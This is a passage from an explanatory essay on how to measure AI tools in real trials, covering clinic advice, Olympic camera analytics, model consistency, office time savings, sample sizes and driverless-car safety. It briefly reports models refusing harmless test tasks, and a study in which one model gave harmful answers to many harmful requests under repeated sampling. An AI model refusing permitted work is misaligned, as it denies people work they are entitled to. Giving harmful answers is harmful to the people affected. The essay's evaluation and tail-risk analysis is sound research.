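Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined a patient, drafted a care plan, read comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently, so the model's advice never affected treatment. Afterwards, the doctor rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

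The study covered 660 visits. For nearly a month, a software error meant doctors always saw the original plan first, so the researchers used doctors' ratings only from the 491 later visits.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and most said the comments were helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in them. The advice prevented some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but led to more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

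The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Their review removed few of the system's mistakes, although developers often present human review as protection against them.

Doctors who judge care from notes cannot see what a health worker failed to notice or record, so the first Penda study is weaker evidence of better care than its size suggests. The same difficulty arose with AI-drafted radiology summaries in Britain's AI Airlock. Where patient outcomes are too rare to measure, examining the same patients a second time is a better check than reviewing their notes.

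### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

A law can require a trial without ensuring that it measures the right things. In May 2023 France authorised the use of software to analyse live security-camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software could alert staff when, for example, a person entered a closed area, but the trial excluded facial recognition. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part.

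The law also required an evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) assessed each detection task separately, and found large differences:

| Task | Committee's view of performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 324 false alerts out of 1,546 |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Police, Paralympics: none false out of 21 |
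| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 41 false out of 346 |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Police, Paralympics: only 2 alerts, neither false |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP, Olympics: 151 false out of 193 |
| Firearms | Uneven | Cannes: at first missed some police weapons and reacted to outstretched arms |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Mistook car lights and illuminated signs for flames |
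| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Cannes: mistook a pavement for a person |

Results on live cameras differed from those in the laboratory tests done before the contract. Operators had adjusted the software in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics disrupted it so badly that they had to switch off some cameras for a time. At the Gare du Nord, a large Paris station, the software mistook puddles and newly installed furniture for abandoned luggage. At a rowing venue outside Paris, moving branches and insects set off intrusion alerts. It would have been hard to include all of these conditions in an offline test, although the developers could certainly have included rain.

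Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 102 were correct, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment, leaving 21 worth checking. At RATP, the software produced 2,085 alerts across three tasks during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 of them to the control room for possible action. Real dangers were rare, so most alerts from even a fairly accurate detector required no response.

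The trial produced much less evidence about what the software missed. To count missed events, someone has to watch the same footage without the software, and the operators rarely had the staff to do this. SNCF compared the alerts with its own incident reports and found no relevant event that the software had missed. The police ran no systematic check. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to test whether the software detected them.

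A low number of false alarms is hard to interpret without a count of misses, because the software may just rarely raise an alarm. RATP set the threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. The software therefore raised no false alarms of this kind, but this doesn't show whether it would detect a real stampede.

Some performance improved with practice. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go to the scene. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen better camera positions and raised the alarm thresholds, and the software recognised soldiers' guns that it had missed before. The improvement came from people learning how to set up the software rather than from the software learning through use, so the festival results alone would have understated what it could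 do.

The Olympics were also an unusually bad time to measure whether the cameras improved security. So many police officers, soldiers and transport staff were on duty that they would have noticed most incidents anyway. The software led SNCF to send staff to only three incidents during the Olympics, all of them intrusions. The system might be more useful at a quiet station at night, or useless there because nobody is close enough to respond.

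The French Sénat concluded in 2025 that the trial's results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It saw several reasons to extend the trial, including unanimous interest among users and the committee's finding that the system, as tested, did not infringe civil liberties. A bill for the 2030 Winter Games then included the trial again, and the Assemblée nationale's report on the bill discusses using the software in connection with those games.

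This is a weak basis for an extension, because a poorly measured trial can always be used to justify another. The first period provided enough evidence to drop fire and fall detection until the software improves. For the remaining tasks, a second period will be more conclusive only if operators stage incidents, count how many the software detects and decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

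### Getting it right every time

Most trials run each case through the system once. That is enough for software that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The Google researchers wrote 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They arranged the tasks in 136 groups of four whose wording, names or layout differed slightly.

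The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. The tasks came in groups of four, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each task in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because a model tends to get any given task right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost reliability came from tasks a model never got right, and half from tasks it got right only sometimes.

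Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on the others in its group. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four tasks, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three on every attempt. A developer who tests one wording of a request may therefore miss a failure that appears when a customer changes a name or reorders the facts.

Models with similar scores on the usual measure can also differ widely in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points below it when all 16 answers had to be right. Part of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures because the tasks were harmless.

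These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that had made at least one model fail during development. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original tasks in the final set right. But they attempted each task only once, so the study cannot show whether a person would be more consistent than a model over 16 attempts.

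The amount of computing a model uses for an answer also affects its reliability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the 16-answer measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. At low effort, nearly all models could still solve at least one task in almost every group, so a test that allows several attempts would not have shown the change. A company that pilots a model at high effort and then releases it at a cheaper, lower-effort setting may release a noticeably less reliable product than the one it tested.

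The insurer could check cheaply for inconsistent answers during its silent trial. It could take 200 claims, reword each one in three ways without changing the facts, and run every version through the tool four times at the setting it plans to use. If the tool sends the same claim to different queues, at least one of its answers must be wrong, and the insurer can learn this before the claim settles.

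## What trials show about time and cost

Unreliable answers cost time, because somebody has to catch them or put the results right. Two deductions therefore turn the time a tool seems to save into a net saving:

net saving per task = time saved − time spent checking − (share of tasks needing rework × time per rework)

Suppose a tool saves ten minutes on each letter an office writes. The writer spends four minutes checking the draft, and 8% of the letters contain a mistake that takes 40 minutes to sort out:

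10 − 4 − 0.08 × 40 = 2.8 minutes

The tool still saves time, but less than a third of what the writer notices while drafting. If 15% of the letters needed rework, it would save nothing. Careless checking can reduce the actual saving even as the apparent saving grows. A writer who checks for only one minute seems to save nine minutes, but if rework then rises to 20% of letters, the net saving falls to one minute. The rework share should include only mistakes beyond those people make without the tool, since the insurer's claims handlers already choose the wrong queue 8% of the time.

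Evaluators can directly time how long users spend checking and reworking a tool's output. The time saved is harder to measure because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without the tool. Evaluators either ask users how long the task would have taken without it or compare their times with those of other people, or on other tasks, where the tool wasn't available.

### What civil servants reported about Copilot

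From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for the time they saved, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counting the highest as 60 minutes, and did not subtract time spent on checking or rework. Only 7,115 people replied, and they may have been the more enthusiastic users. If the users who didn't reply saved half as much, the average for all users would be under 18 minutes a day.

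The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined the same product more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers 1,000 licences over three months. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. For a week, 300 of these users kept diaries of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If a user discarded Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

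| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

When each kind of task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries, the adjustments remove more than half of the reported saving. They may be slightly too strict, because a picture that nobody would have made before can still be useful. But without them, a user who spends half an hour on an unnecessary picture can report saving two hours.

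The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. People with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, while the others took almost 42. They also made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. If correcting the slides took more than eight minutes, the saving would disappear. In Excel, the Copilot users were both slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

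The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This is only weak evidence against Copilot because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

The Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with those of 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This design is better than surveying users alone, but the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured how long tasks took before the trial, and the survey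 answers were the staff's own estimates.

A larger randomised trial suggests that estimates of this size are at least plausible. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom got an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two hours less per week on email, or 24 minutes per working day.

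### Measured and believed speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to distrust self-reported savings. In this trial by the research group METR, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

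| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Trial result | +19% |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that it took 80 with AI, when it actually took about 119.

The trial result also relied on the developers' own time records, which the researchers checked against screen recordings. But developers recorded only how long each task took, and random assignment provided the comparison, whereas the estimate afterwards required them to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. An organisation that can't afford observers can copy this design by using coin flips for the random assignment and timesheets for the records.

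Checking and rework contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects very well, with an average of five years' experience on each, so they had less to gain from its help. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which may be a benefit even when the work is slower.

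The result applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to new projects or unfamiliar code, and thought better models might speed up even these developers. The estimate of the slowdown was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers using an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most.

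The two results can both be right, because the studies involved different developers and projects and measured different things. Becker and colleagues point out that a count of completed work can rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so AI could not inflate the count in this way.

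### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI (METR, February 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. This problem will affect many trials of popular products.

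METR still collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both results were compatible with anything from a useful speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

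A trial can miss most of an AI tool's benefit if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves five minutes on each of six tasks and an hour on each of the other four, which cuts the total time by 27%. If the developer withholds those four because they would be the most tedious to do by hand, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

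METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the problem. The study's other difficulties came from how people now use AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even more might refuse to take part. A trial is easier for an employer introducing its first AI tool. In the insurer's randomised trial, the offices that wait until September just keep working as they always have. The longer the insurer delays the trial, the more likely staff in those offices will already depend on some other AI tool.

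### Faster at which tasks

A speed-up also depends on which tasks evaluators count. METR (2026) illustrated this in May with an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. An AI tool halves the time needed for each piece of code. The same work now takes six hours, so the engineer is 33% faster. But if the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, they produce four documents and eight pieces of code. That work would have taken 12 hours without the tool, so by this measure the engineer is 50% faster.

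Under METR's assumptions, the value of the work rises by an amount between the two figures. If the tool lets people write code five times as fast, and a piece of code used to take five hours, the range widens to between 67% and 200%. When a tool makes some kinds of work faster, people do more of them, including tasks that were not worth doing before. The Copilot diaries included such tasks.

The lower figure is the right one for the insurer. It receives the same 1,000 claims a week whichever tool it buys, so it can compare how long the old tasks take. In research or programming, where workers choose many of their own tasks, evaluators should set the list of tasks before the trial or ask about the value of the work as well as its speed.

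Another METR project took the second approach, surveying 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR knew of only one study that had compared estimates and measurements of the same thing for the same people, which was its own 2025 trial. Nobody knows,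 therefore, how much to discount such answers in general.

Counting output has the opposite weakness, because an accurate count can still be a poor measure of value. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

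### Timing the whole job

A tool can speed up one step of a job without shortening the whole job. *Ambient scribe in general practice* describes a trial of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Outside observers timed consultations before and after doctors started using it. Doctors spent 42.7 seconds less on notes per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter overall. The doctors had to review every draft, and some drafts were inaccurate.

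*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a similar pattern in simulated consultations. The time spent on notes fell by 69%, from about 36% of the consultation to 11%. Consultations were also shorter on average, even including the time spent editing the notes, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clinic that hoped to see more patients would need to know the change in total consultation time, not just the 69% that a supplier could truthfully advertise.

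*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer-service staff an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. Staff could use, change or ignore its suggestions. Those with the assistant finished chats faster and got better customer ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not measurably change, so the faster chats did not, on average, create more repeat work.

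The average results did not show that the best staff did worse with the assistant. Chats became faster mainly for staff with lower ratings before the trial. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again. Staff handled several chats at once, and when the best of them used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted routines that already worked well. Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023, so a newer one might help its best staff more. Any company can check for this problem by comparing results for its strongest and weakest staff, and it may save more by giving the tool only to those it helps.

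### Costs outside the trial

Short trials often don't allow enough time for people to learn a tool. In the government's Copilot trial, many users mentioned a learning curve, and some were too busy to take part in the training. Some departments did not finish handing out licences until the end of the first month, and the last month overlapped with Christmas. Suppose someone needs five hours to learn to use the letter-writing tool. At a net saving of 2.8 minutes per letter, they would have to write 107 letters to recover that time. At one letter per working day, that would take more than five months, so a three-month trial would show a loss even if the tool were worth having. A trial can also overstate a tool's benefit if it measures early enthusiasm that later fades.

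The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a separate assessment. Its licence-holders used Copilot a little more than once per working day on average, so it is realistic to assume light use. If a licence for the letter-writing tool costs £20 a month and staff time costs £25 an hour, using it for one letter on each of 20 working days saves 56 minutes a month. That time is worth about £23, which leaves £3 after the licence fee.

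Some suppliers charge by use instead, particularly for AI agents that work for a long time on each task. The 2.8 minutes saved on each letter would be worth £1.17, so if the computing cost £1 per letter, the office would gain 17p. A cheaper setting would help only if it did not increase rework.

A trial that measures only the tool's users will also leave out work that they pass to others. If a colleague has to deal with the faulty letters, the writer saves six minutes per letter but the colleague loses 3.2. The writer could accurately report a six-minute saving in a survey, even though the net saving is only 2.8 minutes per letter.

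Software teams may already have this problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Faster percentage growth in review time does not prove that the teams lost time overall. If a developer's weekly coding time falls from 20 hours to 16 and reviewing rises from one hour to two, the net saving is three hours. To measure the overall effect, a team needs to add up the hours of everyone involved, including whoever responds when the software fails. The insurer should likewise count investigators' time in its pilot if the tool sends them claims they have to return.

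### What happens to the saved time

Even when a trial measures time savings correctly, workers may not get more done. In the trial at 66 firms, users of the AI tool spent less time on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers detected no change in the quantity or mix of their tasks.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports similar results from a national survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea, conducted in May and June 2025. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about 18 minutes a day in a 40-hour week. But those who saved more time did not report producing more; the correlation between the two was 0.008, which is almost zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure during the working day. Because the survey relied on self-reports and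 did not randomly assign AI use, it cannot show that AI caused either the time savings or the lack of extra output.

Some Copilot users in British government offices said they spent the time they saved on more valuable work, while others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may benefit the employee and even the employer, but a department should not also count that time as money saved.

Doctors have used some of the time saved by AI note-taking to see more patients. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI note-taking. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments than the other clinicians did. They also saw about half a patient more per week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered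 Digital Health Transformation*. For a clinician with 32 hours of appointments a week, the time saved comes to about 54 minutes. If a visit takes 20 minutes, the additional visits take about ten of those minutes. The adopters were not chosen at random and may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having more room in their schedules.

Small time savings are hard to use when they are spread across many people. If the insurer cuts staff time from 4.2 to 3.5 minutes per claim, it saves 700 minutes a week over its 1,000 claims. Each of its 40 handlers gains less than 18 minutes a week, which is too little to take on other work. Managers could move all the sorting to fewer people and give the others different work, such as calling customers whose claims are late. If the insurer's case for buying the tool depends on this change, the pilot should include it and count the additional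 calls as well as the minutes saved.

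## How long and how large a trial must be

In the insurer's pilot, ten handlers use the tool for two months and sort about 2,250 claims. If the tool lost a claim altogether, a customer would be left waiting indefinitely. Suppose this never happens during the pilot. That result is still compatible with one lost claim in 750, or about 70 a year across the company, so the insurer can't conclude that the fault doesn't exist.

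### What a clean trial rules out

That figure comes from the rule of three: if n independent uses show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To derive it, suppose each use fails with probability p. The chance that all n uses succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such trials would have no failures.

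A trial of 10,000 uses with no failures is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a billion uses would have 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial cannot show this.

A trial needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of revealing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses on average. With 10,000 uses, the chance is only 63%.

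A trial that passes only if nothing goes wrong will also reject many good systems. Suppose a developer wants to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, and the true rate is three times better, at 1 in 30,000. A trial of 30,000 uses will still show at least one failure 63% of the time. The developer can allow for a few failures by planning a larger trial:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Uses needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
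|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17/n | 170,000 |

As with any stopping rule, the developer has to choose the row before the trial starts.

### Telling two systems apart

Many trials compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Telling a 5% error rate from a 4% one takes about 6,700 cases per group. At 1,000 claims a week, the insurer would need more than 13 weeks of all its claims to fill both groups. Telling 5% from 2.5% takes only about 900 cases per group, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional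 to the square of the difference.

The insurer's canary release is much smaller, comparing 400 claims on the new version with 3,600 on the old one. Suppose handlers move 10% of the old version's claims to the other queue. If the new version's true rate is 15%, the canary has about a 50% chance of triggering its limit of five percentage points. If the true rate is 18%, the chance is about 93%. The canary will therefore probably detect a bad update, but it will usually miss one that is only slightly worse than the old version.

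### Many uses by few people

These formulas assume that every use is an independent test. But if 100 people use a tool 100 times each, each person will tend to ask for similar things in similar ways. In an extreme case, a fault might appear every time for people who write in Welsh and never for anyone else. The trial then amounts to only 100 independent tests, and after 10,000 uses without a fault, the fault could still affect 3% of users.

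A model's failures can be concentrated in a narrow set of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b, run at low effort, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester could run thousands of versions without that fraction and see few of the failures.

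Statisticians measure how alike one person's results are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if they are identical. If each person contributes m uses, the effective number of independent uses is roughly:

total uses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, the 10,000 uses by 100 people provide as much information as about 1,700 independent uses. The upper bound on the failure rate after a trial with no failures then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 18 in 10,000.

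A longer trial cannot always make up for having too few people. Suppose the insurer gives the tool to 20 of its handlers, compares them with the other 20, and ρ is 0.01. However long the trial lasts, each group provides no more information than 20/0.01 = 2,000 independent claims, far short of 6,700. The insurer would do better to randomly choose for each claim whether the handler sees the tool's answer, much as METR did with programming tasks. Each handler then handles claims both with and without the tool's answer, so most of the differences between handlers cancel out.

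### Checking the results every day

A manager who checks the results every morning and stops at the first statistically significant difference will raise too many false alarms. If two versions are equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when it is run once at the end, but about 25% of the time when it is run on each of the 20 working days of a four-week canary. That rate is lower than the 64% for 20 unrelated measures because each day's total includes the data from all the days before.

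The insurer can avoid this by testing only once, on a date chosen in advance, or by using a stricter test each day. With 20 evenly spaced checks, a significance level of about 0.75% at each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The insurer can also make the early checks very strict and the last one close to 5%, so that only a very strong result ends the trial early. Both ways of checking repeatedly may require a somewhat larger trial to keep the same power.

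The insurer can still watch for harm more closely than it tests for benefit. Pausing the canary over a false alarm loses only a few days, so the insurer can set a daily limit on complaints or lost claims that triggers a pause on fairly weak evidence. It should wait until the planned date to decide whether the new version is better.

### How far a driverless car must travel

The numbers become much larger when the failure is a death. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. With no deaths, they would need about 275 million miles, which the rule of three also gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to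 cover that distance.

Harder questions, or a wish to allow for some deaths, require far more driving:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
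| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving before release to prove that their cars caused fewer deaths. Regulators who issue permits for driverless cars therefore have to rely partly on other evidence. The required distance also depends on the standard of proof. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

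Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's 275 million, which applies only if nobody dies. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it does not publish a separate comparison for them. A fleet with the 2013 national death rate would average about three deaths over this distance, and would have one or none about a fifth of the time by chance.

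One death can therefore change the results noticeably. This is true even if the driverless car did not cause it, because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported such a death in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

The record supports a much stronger conclusion about serious crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could produce a count of three even if the long-run average were as high as about nine, so the reduction is still about 85% or more.

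Waymo could show this without billions of miles because the difference is far larger than the 20% in RAND's example. A difference that large would also make it easier to show a lower death rate. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below RAND's human rate, a total of about 580 million miles would give Waymo an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower. At its reported pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total about 18 months after June 2026. If the rate were only 20% lower, the 11 billion miles needed would take more than 50 years at that pace.

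Data on more common outcomes became useful much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance, so even having none would have proved little about Waymo's rate of serious crashes.

The comparison covers only the conditions in which Waymo has driven. It leaves out motorways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that have already been mapped. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also combines all versions of its software, since separate figures would rest on far fewer miles. Outsiders can check the crash counts, because Waymo takes them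 from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator.

### Near misses and lesser harms

A developer that cannot wait for rare events can count more common ones that usually accompany them. In RAND's table, showing that self-driving cars match the human injury rate takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, compared with 275 million for the death rate. The insurer could likewise count wrong refusals that handlers catch in time, which will be more common than those that reach a customer.

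Using minor failures as a substitute for serious ones works only if the ratio between them is known and stays about the same with the new system. About one in 18 injury crashes is serious in Waymo's human benchmark, but only about one in 60 in its own record. An estimate based on injury crashes would therefore have shown an 82% reduction in serious crashes, when the measured reduction was 95%.

The ratio probably changed because the mix of crashes changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Here the substitute made the system look less safe than it was, but it can also make a system look safer than it is. A system that avoids all the small mistakes people make, but occasionally makes a disastrous one that people never would, will look excellent when judged by near misses.

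### Deliberately hard cases

Testers can also focus on the situations where failures are most likely. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A few dozen cases like these contain more dangerous moments than millions of ordinary miles. But they come from human mistakes, so testers cannot use them to find crashes that only software would cause.

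To convert a score on hard cases into an overall failure rate, testers also need to know how common such cases are in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of the insurer's claims involve a damaged roof and no photographs, and all the tool's failures occur among them. The insurer tests 1,000 such claims and finds 20 failures, or 2%. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000. The insurer would have had to test about 100,000 claims from ordinary use to find as many failures.

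Importance sampling is a statistical method that tests inputs likely to cause failures more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. Ordinary sampling takes ten million answers to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned from early failures which versions of a maths problem to try next. It needed up to 156 times fewer answers for the same precision, though the reduction was often much smaller.

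In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal calculations, rather than the questions, to make harmful answers more common. They then used the results to estimate how often the unaltered model would give such answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

Testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

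Targeted sampling assumes that the sample includes every important kind of failure. If the tool also fails on boat claims and the insurer tests only roof claims, the insurer's estimate will be too low, however many claims it tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared importance-sampling estimates with direct counts on programming tasks. When the sample contained few of the failures that occur in ordinary use, the estimates could be far below the true count. They could also be far above it if one rare failure appeared once and received a very large weight.

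### Replaying old conversations

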